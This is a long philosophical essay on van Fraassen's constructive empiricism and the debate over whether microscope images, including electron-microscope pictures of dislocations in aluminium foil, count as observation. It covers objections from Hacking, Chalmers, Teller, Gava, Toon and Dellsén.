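Van Fraassen gives this account in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), and according to Kusch most of it reappears word for word in his 2008 book *Scientific Representation*. He proposes thinking of the microscope as an engine that creates new phenomena for people to observe. Seventeenth-century enthusiasts thought of it as a window into an invisible world. Robert Hooke expected it to show atoms soon, and Henry Power even hoped to see atoms of light.

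He illustrates this with an electromagnet under a sheet of paper covered in iron filings. When someone switches on the current, the filings form a visible pattern of curved lines, which a theory of magnetism must predict correctly. A person can accept all this without believing that invisible lines of force fill the space around the magnet. Van Fraassen treats the picture on a microscope's screen in the same way, as a new observable effect.

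He does the same with light itself. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box through which a bright beam passes without striking the walls or anything else inside. Someone who looks in through a small opening sees only darkness. When she moves a lever to slide an object into the beam, she sees the object shine brightly, but she never sees the light. Ancient atomists thought light was a stream of tiny particles, while Aristotle thought it was a state of the air or water between the eye and the object. Both views could explain familiar facts about when things are visible. Van Fraassen wants the reader to recognise that a person could have accepted those facts and been agnostic about whether light is a thing at all.

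A rainbow also looks like a thing. People count rainbows and point to them, but no coloured arch stands over the fields. An observer with the sun behind her sees the bow along a circle about 42 degrees from the shadow of her head. If she walks 100 metres sideways along a sheet of rain, light reaches her from different drops and the bow moves 100 metres with her, whereas a real arch would stay where it was. Two people standing apart therefore see their rainbows in different places, even when both say they are looking at the same one.

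Van Fraassen describes this in terms of invariances, meaning what stays the same when the observer changes. A rainbow lacks the invariance of a solid object, since observers in different places don't agree on its location. But it has much more invariance than a dream or an after-image, because everyone who looks from a suitable place sees it at the same angle of 42 degrees, and a camera records it. Since there is still no arch, van Fraassen calls the rainbow a "public hallucination".

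Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, objects that van Fraassen never explains why the constant angle isn't enough to make the rainbow a real thing. Van Fraassen could reply that the angle belongs to a real arrangement of sun, drops and observer, which doesn't require a real arch. That seems right about rainbows, but it means that invariance is evidence of some structure. The question is then which structure, as it is for a microscopist looking at a picture of a platelet.

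Van Fraassen counts mirages, shadows and reflections in water as public hallucinations, and he adds the images that microscopes produce. He excludes photographs and paintings because they are solid objects. Some public hallucinations are pictures of real things, as a reflection of a tree is, but a rainbow is not a picture of an arch. A diagram in his 2008 book groups microscope images with reflections and shadows as things that can count as copies, but it puts the microscope images in brackets. Kusch explains the brackets as a sign that van Fraassen is agnostic about whether microscope images really are copies.

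Van Fraassen admits that the comparison with rainbows is incomplete. Nobody can consistently treat a rainbow as a picture of a real arch, but people can treat a microscope image as a picture of a small object with the same structure. He calls this difference important but irrelevant to his point about the status of the image. The comparison therefore shows only that something can be stable, public and easy to photograph without being a thing or a picture of one. It gives no particular reason to doubt the platelet, because people learned that a rainbow is not a real arch by moving around, and pictures of platelets pass many tests of that kind.

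### The geometry of a reflection

Van Fraassen treats the microscope differently from the pond because people can examine a tree as well as its reflection. Suppose a viewer's eyes are 1.5 metres above the water, and the top of a tree is 10.5 metres above the water and 24 metres from her horizontally. Light leaves a flat surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so she should see the reflected treetop at a point on the water 3 metres in front of her. She can measure these distances and then look. If she looks from different positions and the reflection keeps appearing where she calculated it would, she has good grounds for saying that it is a picture of the tree.

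For a platelet, she can measure the image and the position of her eye but can't hold a ruler against the object. If the image is 20 millimetres wide and the magnification is 10,000, the platelet should be 0.002 millimetres wide, assuming the instrument enlarges a real object in a fixed proportion. Van Fraassen argues that someone who calls the image a picture of a platelet is postulating the geometrical relations between the object, the image and the eye, whereas with the tree she gathers information about them. Marc Alspector-Kelly objects that even looking straight at a tree presupposes some geometry. Kusch answers that the two cases still differ in degree, because she can inspect more of the geometry at the pond.

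The contrast holds for platelets but is weaker for microscopes. Someone can put the seventh-step disc, with its half-millimetre letters, under a low-power microscope, read the letters both with her naked eye and in the image, and compare their shapes and spacing much as she compared the tree with its reflection. The microscope has then passed the same sort of test as the pond. She postulates that it will go on working the same way for smaller things.

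Abbe's limit gives a careful user good reason to stop extrapolating at some size, but a good light microscope can resolve detail several hundred times finer than the eye can see. A platelet is well above Abbe's limit, and van Fraassen's argument from geometry gives no other reason to expect the extrapolation to fail at that size.

Van Fraassen answers this kind of pressure by arguing that people can be wrong to treat something as a thing even when it seems to behave like one. His example is subatomic particles. In the early twentieth century, experiments produced effects that encouraged physicists to think of particles as lasting individuals with mass that move from place to place. Later theory undermined this picture, because the number of particles can lack a definite value and can differ between observers in different states of motion. Van Fraassen suggests that particles may be more like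 rainbows in that respect. The example shows that such effects can mislead us about whether something is a thing, but it doesn't make belief in platelets any riskier, because it depends on peculiarities of quantum physics that have no obvious counterpart in platelets.

### What the agnostic may do

On van Fraassen's permissive view of rationality, people are free to believe what microscopes show or to withhold belief. In 2001 he called such beliefs "supererogatory", a word for good deeds that go beyond duty. He also says that agnostics take a risk, since by withholding belief they may lose a worthwhile way of seeing the world.

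His argument for this permission starts with Siméon Denis Poisson, a French mathematician who believed that light consists of particles. Poisson tried to refute Augustin Fresnel's wave theory by pointing out that it predicted a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round object. An experiment then showed the spot. Van Fraassen rejects a defence Poisson might have given afterwards, that he had been wrong but no rational person could have believed anything else on the earlier evidence. The particle theory might have been the better choice if Poisson had been forced to choose between the two, but nobody had to choose, so he could have waited.

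Van Fraassen adds that if evidence could compel belief, then reason would sometimes have forbidden people to reject something false. He finds that uncomfortable, though he grants that it follows from any view on which evidence settles exactly what a person should believe. Many people will find it less troubling. If a juror has overwhelming evidence for a verdict that later turns out to be wrong, it seems natural to say that the evidence required that verdict at the time. The argument also applies equally to observable things, such as crimes, so it can't explain why agnosticism would be more reasonable about unobservable things, such as platelets.

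Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, rejects the permission to withhold belief. She thinks the evidence for atoms has been rationally compelling since Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century. Perrin measured the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid, and the results agreed with predictions Einstein had derived from the theory that matter consists of molecules. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had treated atoms as a useful aid to teaching and research, came to believe in them.

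Van Fraassen doesn't object to Perrin's experiments. He thinks they connected atomic theory more closely to measurement and defeated rival ways of modelling matter, and that none of this requires belief in molecules. Maddy can't see what is wrong with the evidence as it stands. She cites a 2015 remark by van Fraassen that his dispute with realists is about the aim of science, not about whether unobservable things exist. But he also admitted that the dispute would be moot if evidence could establish that they do. His position therefore depends on a general claim about what people must believe on the basis of evidence, and examining any one experiment won't settle that claim.

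Van Fraassen doesn't insist on exactly where the line between observable and unobservable falls. He says he doesn't much mind if the reader rejects his view of the light microscope, provided she accepts it for the electron microscope. He remarks that light microscopes don't reveal all that much of the universe anyway. He would lose his point only if philosophers decided that no such line was relevant to understanding science. Votsis thinks van Fraassen may be softening his earlier position here.

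It would be a large concession to Hacking. If whatever a light microscope shows counts as observable, then so do Malpighi's capillaries, most living cells and the letters on the tiny grids. Skaer's dots would count too, since a fluorescence microscope is a light microscope. Viruses, molecules and atoms would remain unobservable. Hacking could then make the grid argument with an electron microscope instead, and people could check the letters through a light microscope until they were too small to read. At the first step where people couldn't read them, van Fraassen would face the question he now faces at the eighth step.

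### The charge of scepticism

Norton thinks van Fraassen's view is a form of scepticism and should be called "constructive skepticism". He begins by objecting that van Fraassen, in his constructive empiricism, says what accepting a theory involves but not when the evidence makes a theory worth accepting. One successful prediction surely isn't enough, and even a theory's claims about observable things go far beyond anything people have seen.

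In 1980 van Fraassen recognised that if his arguments against inferring the truth about unobservable things were good, similar arguments might show that evidence never supports any conclusion beyond itself. He called that result unacceptable. Norton couldn't follow van Fraassen's answer to the problem, and reads his later work as gradually giving in to that conclusion. In 1985 van Fraassen called inductive logic "a make-believe theory". In 2007 he wrote that there is no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond the evidence, which means that evidence alone never entitles anyone to do so. He added that the reason for stopping at the observable must also be something other than evidence.

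Norton gives an example that shows how odd that stopping place can be. Migratory birds can sense the earth's magnetic field. If humans acquired the same sense, the field would become observable and constructive empiricists could believe in it. At present they may not count it as observed, although people with compasses have mapped it in detail and perhaps know it better than any bird. In *Experience generalized*, Norton argues that experience has authority because an unbroken physical process connects people to what they study, and that instruments can provide such a process without human senses.

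Van Fraassen can reply that he doesn't share the sceptic's conclusion that people have no right to believe in things they haven't seen. *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* quotes his example of a man who hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, and whose cheese disappears. The man concludes that there really is a mouse, not just that things will continue as if there were one. A constructive empiricist can agree, because a mouse is observable. If everything observable is as it would be with a mouse in the house, then there is a mouse in the house. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, also denies that giving up inference to the best explanation as a rule leads to outright scepticism.

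Van Fraassen can also give a reason for limiting belief to the observable, so long as he doesn't present it as a matter of evidence. A doctor who is agnostic about platelets can make all the same predictions as one who believes in them. The mouse allows no such halfway position, because a person who expects everything observable to be as if there were a mouse already believes in it.

This shows that van Fraassen isn't a sceptic in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't give Norton what he wants from empiricism, an account of when experience gives people good reason to believe something. Van Fraassen permits the man to believe in the mouse, but he has no rule of evidence under which the man would be wrong to remain undecided. His only general requirement is coherence, which he says puts no limit on the factual content of belief. He therefore permits someone to suspend belief about the grid at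 the eighth step, and would equally permit someone to suspend belief at the third, before looking at a disc whose letters are 8 millimetres high.

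## The case that using an instrument well takes theory

Some philosophers trust microscope images as much as Hacking does but think he underestimates the role of theory. They believe that people who use an instrument well rely on theory throughout, and may not notice because they absorbed it in training.

Dudley Shapere made a similar argument in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982). Physicists say they observe the centre of the sun when they detect neutrinos, particles that escape from it almost undisturbed, even though nobody perceives a neutrino. Shapere concluded that what counts as observation depends on what physicists already know about the source, the particle's journey and the detector. Hacking considers Shapere's remark that theory determines what we call observation and answers "Only partially", pointing to the microscopists before Abbe.

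Shapere was writing about background information, meaning established results that scientists build on. Relying on such results is not in itself a reason for doubt. The problem arises when someone needs a theory to interpret a picture and then offers the picture as evidence for that theory. Kosso (1998) suggests in *Observation* that this circularity can be avoided if the theory behind an observation is independent of the theory being tested. Hacking claims that observations through microscopes have this independence, whether the specimen is a cell or a crystal. His claim seems right about cells, but it is wrong about an early use of the electron microscope on crystals, which Chalmers (2003) examined in *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*.

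### Dark lines in aluminium foil

The atoms in a crystal sit in regular planes. When someone bends a piece of metal permanently, some of these planes slide over others. If a whole plane had to slide at once, metals would be far stronger than they are. Instead, the sliding spreads gradually behind a line of misaligned atoms called a dislocation, much as people can move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it. According to LibreTexts' *Introduction* to dislocations, Orowan, Taylor and Polanyi independently proposed this explanation in 1934.

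In 1956, Peter Hirsch, Robert Horne and Michael Whelan at Cambridge put beaten aluminium foil in an electron microscope and saw dark lines inside the metal. Most of the lines lay in the boundaries between small regions of crystal. Some moved, rapidly or in slow jerks, along the planes where layers of aluminium slide past each other. The researchers identified the lines as dislocations and estimated a density equivalent to about 100 per square micrometre. Hirsch recalled in Current Contents' *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987) that a group in Geneva also revealed dislocations in thin foils in 1956. Wilsdorf, a researcher at the Franklin Institute, credited the technique with immediately giving experimental proof of many ideas in dislocation theory.

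A biologist who had learned from platelets that dark means dense would misread the lines in these pictures as threads of dense material. When a crystal is suitably tilted, its planes diffract part of the electron beam in a fixed direction. The microscopist blocks that part with a small aperture, so areas that diffract more electrons look darker. The planes bend around a dislocation, so they diffract a different share of the beam than the flat planes nearby do, and the dislocation shows up as a line. This line is typically about 10 nanometres wide, more than thirty times the distance between neighbouring atoms, so it doesn't show how the atoms are arranged.

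Howie and Whelan (1961), in *Diffraction contrast of electron microscope images of crystal lattice defects*, developed the mathematics. Displaced atoms change the phase of the waves they diffract, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. A displacement R changes the phase by

2π g · R

Here g is an arrow at right angles to the diffracting planes, with a length of 1 divided by their spacing. We find g · R by multiplying the matching coordinates of the two arrows and adding the results. If the atoms move only within their own planes, like cards sliding over each other in a pack, g · R is zero and the diffracted wave does not change.

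The atoms around a dislocation move mostly along its Burgers vector b, an arrow that gives the direction and distance of the sliding. A dislocation is therefore invisible or faint when g · b = 0, according to teaching notes from Kiel University. In aluminium, b usually lies along one of six directions, with coordinates such as ½(1, 1, 0) or ½(0, 1, 1). If the operator tilts the foil so that g is (2, 0, 0), a dislocation with b = ½(1, 1, 0) gives g · b = 1 and shows up, but one with b = ½(0, 1, 1) gives 0 and vanishes. Dislocations with b along two of the six directions vanish in this picture. If all six were equally common, anyone counting the lines would have to multiply by 1.5 to get the true number.

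A blank area between two dislocation lines in an image may be perfect crystal or may contain another dislocation, and a person can't tell which from that image alone. This is a problem even for Hacking's modest claim that a good image preserves the specimen's layout.

### Testing two theories with the same pictures

In this case the theory of the instrument and the theory of the specimen overlap, because working out how the foil diffracts electrons requires assumptions about how its atoms are arranged. Chalmers accepts that the early work on dislocations depended on the theory of the electron microscope, but argues that researchers could still make a strong case simultaneously for their results, for the theory of dislocations and for the theory of the instrument. Creţu (2022), in *Perspectival Instruments*, quotes his remark that the interdependence of theory and data can be used in a way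 that "confounds rather than aids the sceptic".

Tilting the foil shows how this is possible. Suppose a line vanishes when g is (1, 1, 1) and again when g is (0, 0, 2). Only one direction is perpendicular to both, so if both theories are right, b must be ½(1, −1, 0). The line should then appear when g is (2, 0, 0) and vanish when g is (1, 1, −1). If it does the opposite, at least one of the theories is in doubt.

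The boundaries between regions of crystal provide another check. Where two regions meet at a small angle θ, in radians, the simplest kind of boundary should be a row of dislocations spaced b/θ apart. In aluminium, b is 0.286 nanometres, so a boundary with an angle of half a degree should have a dislocation about every 33 nanometres. The microscopist can measure the spacing in the picture and the angle from the diffraction pattern.

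The theories therefore help the researchers read the pictures without guaranteeing that the pictures will agree with the theories. Believing in dislocations doesn't make a dark line disappear at the predicted tilt. The danger of circularity is greater in other work. Swijtink's *Theory of the Apparatus and Theory of the Phenomena* discusses low-dose electron microscopy, where a single exposure is usually unreadable and a computer combines many exposures into one image. Some of the programs start from an informed guess about the specimen's structure and then correct it. A poor procedure of this kind can return whatever its user put in. If someone shifts a thousand pictures of pure noise until each one matches a portrait as well as possible, and then averages them, a faint version of the portrait appears.

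Researchers can sometimes avoid circularity by calibrating their instruments, a remedy Creţu takes from Allan Franklin and colleagues. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether liquids expand with heat seems circular, because the thermometer works by mercury expanding as it warms. But researchers can first calibrate it by comparing it with an electrical thermometer on a task unrelated to expansion.

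The order of events in the dislocation case gives Hacking some support. Hirsch and his colleagues identified the lines as dislocations five years before Howie and Whelan published their fuller theory. They needed to know that the contrast came from diffraction, but they didn't need all of the later mathematics. The pictures were also not the only evidence, since LibreTexts dates the first experimental verification of dislocations to 1947. In 1962, Howie and Whelan presented images of dislocations as confirming their theory of how such images form.

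### What colleagues expect a microscopist to know

Kusch points out that people expect more of a scientist doing research with an electron microscope than of someone looking at a tree. A person can see a tree without having heard of the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular through a peephole and makes one visitor seem far taller than another. But the scientist should know the important ways her images could mislead her and be able to rule them out, and much of the content of textbooks and manuals is meant to help her do so. Nobody expects this of the schoolchildren and doctors who use microscopes successfully without understanding them.

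Training in dislocation imaging is one example. *Dislocation imaging and characterisation in TEM* (Haley, 2023) tells users to photograph a dislocation under a range of diffraction conditions before deciding on its Burgers vector, and recommends checking with g reversed as well. Beginners also have to learn about bend contours, dark bands that appear wherever a slightly buckled foil lies at a strongly diffracting angle. These can move across the image as the foil flexes, so movement alone doesn't show that a dark line is a dislocation.

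Kusch's contrast is real, but it may have more to do with how new the work is than with the instrument. A child looking at onion cells is repeating what thousands of people have done, and her teacher can tell her that the black ring is an air bubble. A researcher studying a new material has to rule out more errors herself.

She also doesn't need to know a theory of electrons. A technician could teach her in an afternoon to recognise a bend contour by tilting the foil slightly, which makes the contour slide across the crystal while the dislocations stay where they are.

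### Four kinds of knowledge

People use "theory" in this dispute for several kinds of knowledge, and Hacking's account can accommodate some of them more easily than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from the platelets | Example from the dislocations |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the radiation | Electron beams and fluorescent dye form images in unrelated ways | Which planes are diffracting, and what this does to the image |
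| Knowledge of preparation damage | Slicing or fixing a platelet might create dots | Dislocations can slip out of a foil when someone thins it |
| Rules of thumb about artifacts | Specks of dust have a recognisable look | Bend contours slide when the foil tilts |
| Theory of the specimen | None needed to see that the dots match | How atoms move around a dislocation |

Rules of thumb fit Hacking's account easily. So does knowledge of preparation damage, since people can often discover it by preparing the same material in two ways and comparing the results. He says that microscopists' conviction comes partly from many "interlocking low level generalizations" that let them control and create what appears in the microscope, and that biologists have no high-powered deductive theory of the cell. People can use such a generalization to predict what will happen if they turn a screw or tilt a slide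 without knowing why it happens, so it can remain true if the theory of optics changes. It also doesn't depend on what the biologist hopes to learn about the cell. This is his answer to the objection that he has brought theory in under another name.

*Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique* (Gandenberger, 2010) shows how far such knowledge can go with another instrument, the cathode-ray oscillograph that Joseph Erlanger, Herbert Gasser and George Bishop built in 1921 to record nerve signals. The voltage from a nerve deflects a beam of electrons, which draws a curve on a screen. The older string galvanometer took about 6 milliseconds to respond fully, roughly ten times as long as a nerve signal takes to reach its peak. The oscillograph showed small extra waves that perhaps nobody had described before, so the researchers couldn't confirm them by checking against another instrument.

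They first applied known, steady voltages and found that the deflection was almost exactly proportional to the voltage between about −15 and +25 millivolts. This didn't show that the oscillograph could follow rapid changes, so they relied on other evidence for that. An alternating current produced the expected curve, and a suddenly applied voltage registered almost at once. When they squeezed a nerve, the main peak of its signal shrank before the later peaks did, which fitted the finding that pressure on a nerve takes away control of movement before sensation.

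They also had an argument from physics. The moving part of such a recorder obeys the equation

M(d²y/dt²) + D(dy/dt) + Cy = f(t)

Here y is the deflection, f(t) is the applied force, M is the mass of the moving part, D is the damping and C is the strength of the force that pulls it back. An electron beam has almost no mass or damping, which leaves Cy = f(t), so the deflection is proportional to the force at every moment. Gandenberger counts seven arguments for trusting the oscillograph's response. Four don't appeal to any underlying mechanism, and no substantial assumption underlies all seven.

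This supports Hacking, but it worked because the researchers could feed known voltages into the oscillograph. Nobody in 1956 could make a foil with dislocations in chosen places, the way people can make a lettered grid, so researchers had to rely more on diffraction theory.

Theory of the specimen is the hardest of the four for Hacking to admit, because he says the physics doesn't depend on the crystals under study. He could reply with the example of a technician who knows no diffraction theory but tilts the foil through many angles and marks every line that appears. If a line vanishes and then returns to the same place when she tilts the foil back, she has good reason to think it was there all along. She might map nearly all the lines this way.

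She still couldn't say what the lines were. *Instruments in Scientific Practice* makes a similar point about a conductivity meter. The meter will go on giving the same reading after physicists change their theories, but people need a theory to interpret that reading as superconductivity. Hacking can accept this, as he does for Skaer's dense bodies.

Both sides can therefore agree that a microscopist must know some of the ways an image can mislead her but needn't be able to derive Abbe's limit. They disagree about what she should rely on when the specimen is unfamiliar. For example, the rule that dark areas are dense works for platelets but fails for aluminium foil. Someone who agrees with Chalmers can say that she needs diffraction theory to know in advance where the rule will fail and to work out what the image leaves out. Hacking can answer that she may discover the failure by tilting the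 foil or trying another instrument, and that the theory often comes later.

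## Whether looking through an instrument counts as observing

Constructive empiricists who accept a theory believe its claims about observable things. If looking through a microscope counts as observing, then cells are observable, and a constructive empiricist who accepts cell biology has to believe in them. Realists who could show that it counts would win the argument about cells without disputing anything else in van Fraassen's philosophy.

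The usual example in this debate is the paramecium, a single-celled pond organism with thousands of tiny beating hairs. It is a poor example because a person with normal sight can make out details of about 0.07 millimetres at reading distance, and so can see a large paramecium as a pale speck in a drop of water. That makes the paramecium observable by van Fraassen's own definition, although Gava (2014), in *Do Constructive Empiricists See Paramecia Too?*, gives its average size as about 0.25 millimetres and says nobody can observe it without a microscope. Its hairs are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick and are not observable, so the arguments still apply to them and to smaller organisms such as bacteria.

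### At the eyepiece

Paul Teller accepted that many instruments give scientists something new to look at. A spectroscope, for example, spreads light out by wavelength to produce a spectrograph, which the scientist observes with the naked eye. But a microscope puts nothing like a spectrograph between the eye and the slide, and Teller argued in *Whither Constructive Empiricism?* (2001) that the person looking through it sees the tiny hairs themselves. According to Kusch, Teller thought it as wrong to say she sees only an image as to say that people see "sense-data", supposed items in the mind, instead of physical objects. The comparison was awkward for van Fraassen, who had written in 1980 that he was sure sense-data do not exist.

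Van Fraassen agreed that people at the eyepiece don't have the experience of seeing an image. But when a projector displays the same output on a wall, people readily say that they see an image there. He thought that nobody could settle what a microscope does by considering only one of these arrangements.

He also distinguished what happens to a person from the person's spontaneous judgement of it. If he trips over a marmot and takes it for a cat, he experiences the event as tripping over a cat. Similarly, when Teller reports seeing real paramecia, he is giving his judgement of the experience, and whether that judgement is correct depends on what happens in the microscope.

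Kusch adds that the judgement isn't independent support for realism, because people make it only when they already think of microscopes as windows. That may be true, but someone who judges that she sees a tree presumably also already trusts her eyes to show her what is in front of them. The projector argument has a similar weakness. A camera can put an image of a tree on the wall too, and nobody concludes that a person standing in front of the tree sees only an image. Kusch accepts this, and says van Fraassen meant only to weaken people's confidence in arguments from how an experience feels. Van Fraassen does weaken it, but he gives no reason to think that the person at the eyepiece isn't seeing the hairs.

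Teller's argument also wouldn't help a realist much beyond light microscopes. Human eyes can't detect electrons, so the user of an electron microscope looks at a glowing screen or a monitor, which is much more like using the spectrograph.

### Correlation and fidelity

Marc Alspector-Kelly's 2004 argument could also cover electron microscopes. On Kusch's account, it holds that people decide what counts as seeing largely by two standards, correlation and fidelity. Correlation is how reliably a causal process connects the perceiver with the thing perceived. Fidelity is how far the things she seems to see are really there and in the right places. The model case is looking at a nearby object in good light, but people also talk of seeing things with night-vision goggles, on television and through the Hubble telescope. They do so because correlation and fidelity are high, even though what happens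 between the object and the eye is very different. Alspector-Kelly thinks both are high for microscopes too, and that scientists, not philosophers, should determine whether they are.

Kusch doubts that people use the word so carefully. Speakers of Finnish and Hungarian say that they "see" a dream, presumably because dreaming resembles seeing. When people first look at pictures from a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show individual atoms, they readily say that it lets them see very small things. They start to take this back when they learn that a computer added all the colours. Kusch admits that nobody has established whether this is because the picture is less faithful or because the process is less like ordinary sight.

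His better reply is that Alspector-Kelly needs an electron microscope's pictures to correlate with things nobody can see unaided, which a constructive empiricist hasn't granted. Engineers can show that the pictures agree with other measurements, but people can read those measurements with the naked eye. Kusch makes the same reply when Alspector-Kelly says that a blood cell under the microscope behaves like a solid object and not like a rainbow. If "blood cell" means the image, this behavior doesn't show that the image is a picture of anything. If it means the object on the slide, Alspector-Kelly has assumed what he wanted to prove.

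Kusch has another answer to Alspector-Kelly's point that looking directly at a tree also relies on optical assumptions. Alspector-Kelly counted the viewer's visual experience among the things whose relations the viewer takes for granted. Kusch doubts that it belongs there, since nobody can photograph an experience.

These replies show that van Fraassen can hold his position consistently, but not that unaided sight is a good limit on belief. Someone who believed only in what people can touch could be just as consistent. She could accept that the view through a window helps her predict what she will feel when she goes outside, but leave open whether there is a moon. If a friend pointed out that sight correlates well with objects, she could answer that this has been shown only for objects within reach. Alspector-Kelly, in *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?*, notes that van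 Fraassen goes further and argues that an empiricist is obliged to limit belief as he describes. Kusch's defence does little to support that claim.

### Moving around the specimen

Gava accuses van Fraassen and Kusch of arguing in a circle. They say that nobody can investigate empirically how the microscope's image is related to the paramecium. Gava asks why not, since people can move the slide, follow a live paramecium as it swims and compare the results from several instruments. If they answer that only unaided perception counts as empirical investigation, they have merely repeated that people can't see the paramecium without a microscope.

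Kusch can again answer that van Fraassen needs only a consistent position, not a proof. But van Fraassen sometimes claims more, for example that a student looking through a microscope is not observing a paramecium. Gava points out that this claim isn't neutral, because someone who is agnostic about whether the paramecium is there should also be agnostic about whether the student sees it.

Gava also proposes tests for observing. One comes from Filip Buekens, who held that an object is observable only if people can identify it from different angles as they or the object moves. Buekens thought microscopic things failed this test because an instrument provides only one angle. Gava replies that users can change the angle by moving the specimen or the microscope.

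The other test comes from Otávio Bueno, a constructive empiricist who accepts some microscopes as means of observation. It requires that a different scene, within the range the instrument can detect, would have given the viewer a correspondingly different experience, and that the same scene would have given her the same experience.

Bueno's test is more useful when applied to particular details than to whole instruments, as Abbe's gratings show. With the first-order beams blocked, someone looking at a grating with lines 2 micrometres apart sees stripes 1 micrometre apart. If she swaps in a grating with lines 1 micrometre apart, she will see much the same stripes, because its first-order beams pass where the other grating's second-order beams did. Her experience doesn't depend on the spacing in the way the test requires, so she isn't observing the spacing. She may still be observing which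 way the lines run, since turning the grating turns the stripes.

*How to Save van Fraassen's Own Antirealism* (Gava 2018) presents Bueno as denying that the scanning tunnelling microscope gives evidence as good as unaided sight, even if electron microscopes do. The tunnelling microscope is a scanning-probe microscope, which moves a probe over a surface instead of forming an image with lenses. It holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre from the surface, and a tiny current crosses the gap. The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre, so the machine can keep it steady by raising and lowering the tip as it scans. A computer then plots the tip's heights as a picture.

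Bueno thinks his conditions may hold for this instrument, but that it is hard to know whether they do. Caution is reasonable because the current depends on both the gap and how easily electrons can enter or leave the surface at that point, so a bump in the picture may not be a bump on the surface. Pictures of graphite often show only every other carbon atom, although the atoms lie in a flat sheet. As with the grating, this is a reason to distrust particular details, but not necessarily everything the instrument shows.

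Van Fraassen could still ask how anyone knows that Bueno's conditions hold for bacteria under a light microscope. Someone can add a drop of antibiotic to the slide and watch the image change. She can see the drop go in without the microscope, but she relies on the microscope to learn that the bacteria burst. Bueno's test therefore has the same gap that Kusch found in Alspector-Kelly's argument. It describes well what observing would require, but a person who doubts the image can also doubt that it meets the requirement.

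### The same physics, or part of the same mind

Other philosophers keep the distinction between observable and unobservable but try to draw the line in a better place. In *Two Kinds of Observation*, Vollmer (2000) argues that people can observe some things too small for the naked eye by the same physical principle as things they can see unaided. She would draw the line where that principle stops applying, and thinks van Fraassen's line reflects only "human chauvinism".

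An ordinary light microscope should pass, since it focuses light with lenses, as the eye does, and diffraction limits both. A scanning tunnelling microscope should fail, because it has no lenses and a computer draws its image. The electron microscope is harder to classify because it also focuses waves with lenses and is limited by diffraction, but its lenses are magnetic and the waves are electron waves, not light. Whether it works on the same principle as the eye depends on how broadly someone describes that principle.

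Vollmer's line depends less on human eyesight than van Fraassen's, but it doesn't separate good evidence from bad. A badly made glass lens works on the same principle as the eye, yet it can make living tissue look covered in globules that aren't there. An excellent electron microscope may work on a different principle and still show the tissue correctly, so it would be a better guide to what to believe.

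In *Empiricism for cyborgs*, Toon (2014) tries to make literal sense of the idea that instruments extend the senses. He starts from the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. They rely on a parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as part of someone's thinking if it happened inside her head also counts when it happens outside.

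Toon asks us to imagine a Martian with the workings of a human eye and a light microscope inside its head. He thinks we would say without hesitation that the Martian perceives cells. A biologist using a microscope relies on the same mechanism, except that part of it lies outside her skull. By the parity principle, she perceives cells too.

Paul Churchland had used a similar story in 1985, about humanoids born with an electron microscope over the left eye. Van Fraassen answered that if we accepted these humanoids as persons, "we" would include them, and whatever they could observe would become observable to us. If we didn't accept them as persons, we couldn't say that they see viruses without assuming that the viruses are there. Toon replies that scientists with microscopes are already such creatures, and we count them as persons.

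Someone might object that Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts it without thinking, whereas a biologist leaves her microscope at work and sometimes doubts it. Toon answers that a Martian whose microscope eye worked only after a good meal, and who sometimes doubted it, would still perceive with it. He admits that if we no longer require constant access and trust, we could end up counting too many things as part of the mind.

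Toon's argument does not depend on anything special to light microscopes. A Martian could equally have an electron microscope or a scanning tunnelling microscope in its head, and the argument would then make viruses and atoms observable to anyone who used these instruments skilfully enough. But a Martian could also be born with a bad microscope that shows gratings with twice as many lines as they have. The Martian would be wrong about gratings even though the microscope was part of its perceptual system. So even if Toon is right that the microscope belongs to the biologist's mind, the biologist still has to find out whether it is a good one.

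### What happens if the line moves

Dellsén, in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), separates two ways instruments can let people observe more. In extrapolation, people extend the range of something they can already observe, as when someone who can measure sizes with a ruler measures smaller ones with a microscope. In augmentation, they detect a kind of property they couldn't observe at all before, such as the spin of an electron. Dellsén finds it implausible to deny that extrapolation is observation. If people saw only images when they used instruments, he argues, a person who put on glasses would stop seeing the street and see an image on her lenses instead, while her friend beside her would still see the street.

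Van Fraassen can answer the objection about glasses, because the street is observable whether or not a particular person needs glasses to see it, but he can't say the same of the hairs of a paramecium, which no one can see unaided. On Dellsén's distinction, measuring those hairs with a light or electron microscope is extrapolation. Measuring with a scanning tunnelling microscope is only partly extrapolation, because its image reflects both the shape of the surface and the behaviour of its electrons.

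Dellsén mainly argues that moving the line between observable and unobservable causes trouble for constructive empiricism. He adapts a 1994 story by Gideon Rosen, who used it against an even more cautious view, on which science aims only to be right about what people actually observe. An archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and she controls the last unexplored site. If she destroys the site, her theory is certain to succeed by that standard. A constructive empiricist can say what is wrong with this, because the buried urns are observable and the theory must be right about them whether or not anyone digs them up.

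Suppose people gained a new sense, or a new instrument that counts as a means of observation, that let them observe magnetic fields. A theory that had been right about everything observable might be wrong about the fields. It would then go from success to failure even though neither the theory nor nature had changed. Dellsén concludes that constructive empiricism gives scientists some reason not to extend what they can observe, and he sees no sign that any scientist worries about this. A realist has no such reason, because whether a theory is true doesn't depend on what people can observe.

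Gava (2024), in a reply also called *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, says that nobody knows that a theory is empirically adequate, so there is no known success to protect. This isn't enough to answer Dellsén. Suppose a scientist gives her theory a 60 per cent chance of being right about everything now counted as observable, and a 50 per cent chance of being right about all that and magnetic fields too. She can tell that counting magnetic fields as observable would reduce her chance of success without knowing whether she has succeeded.

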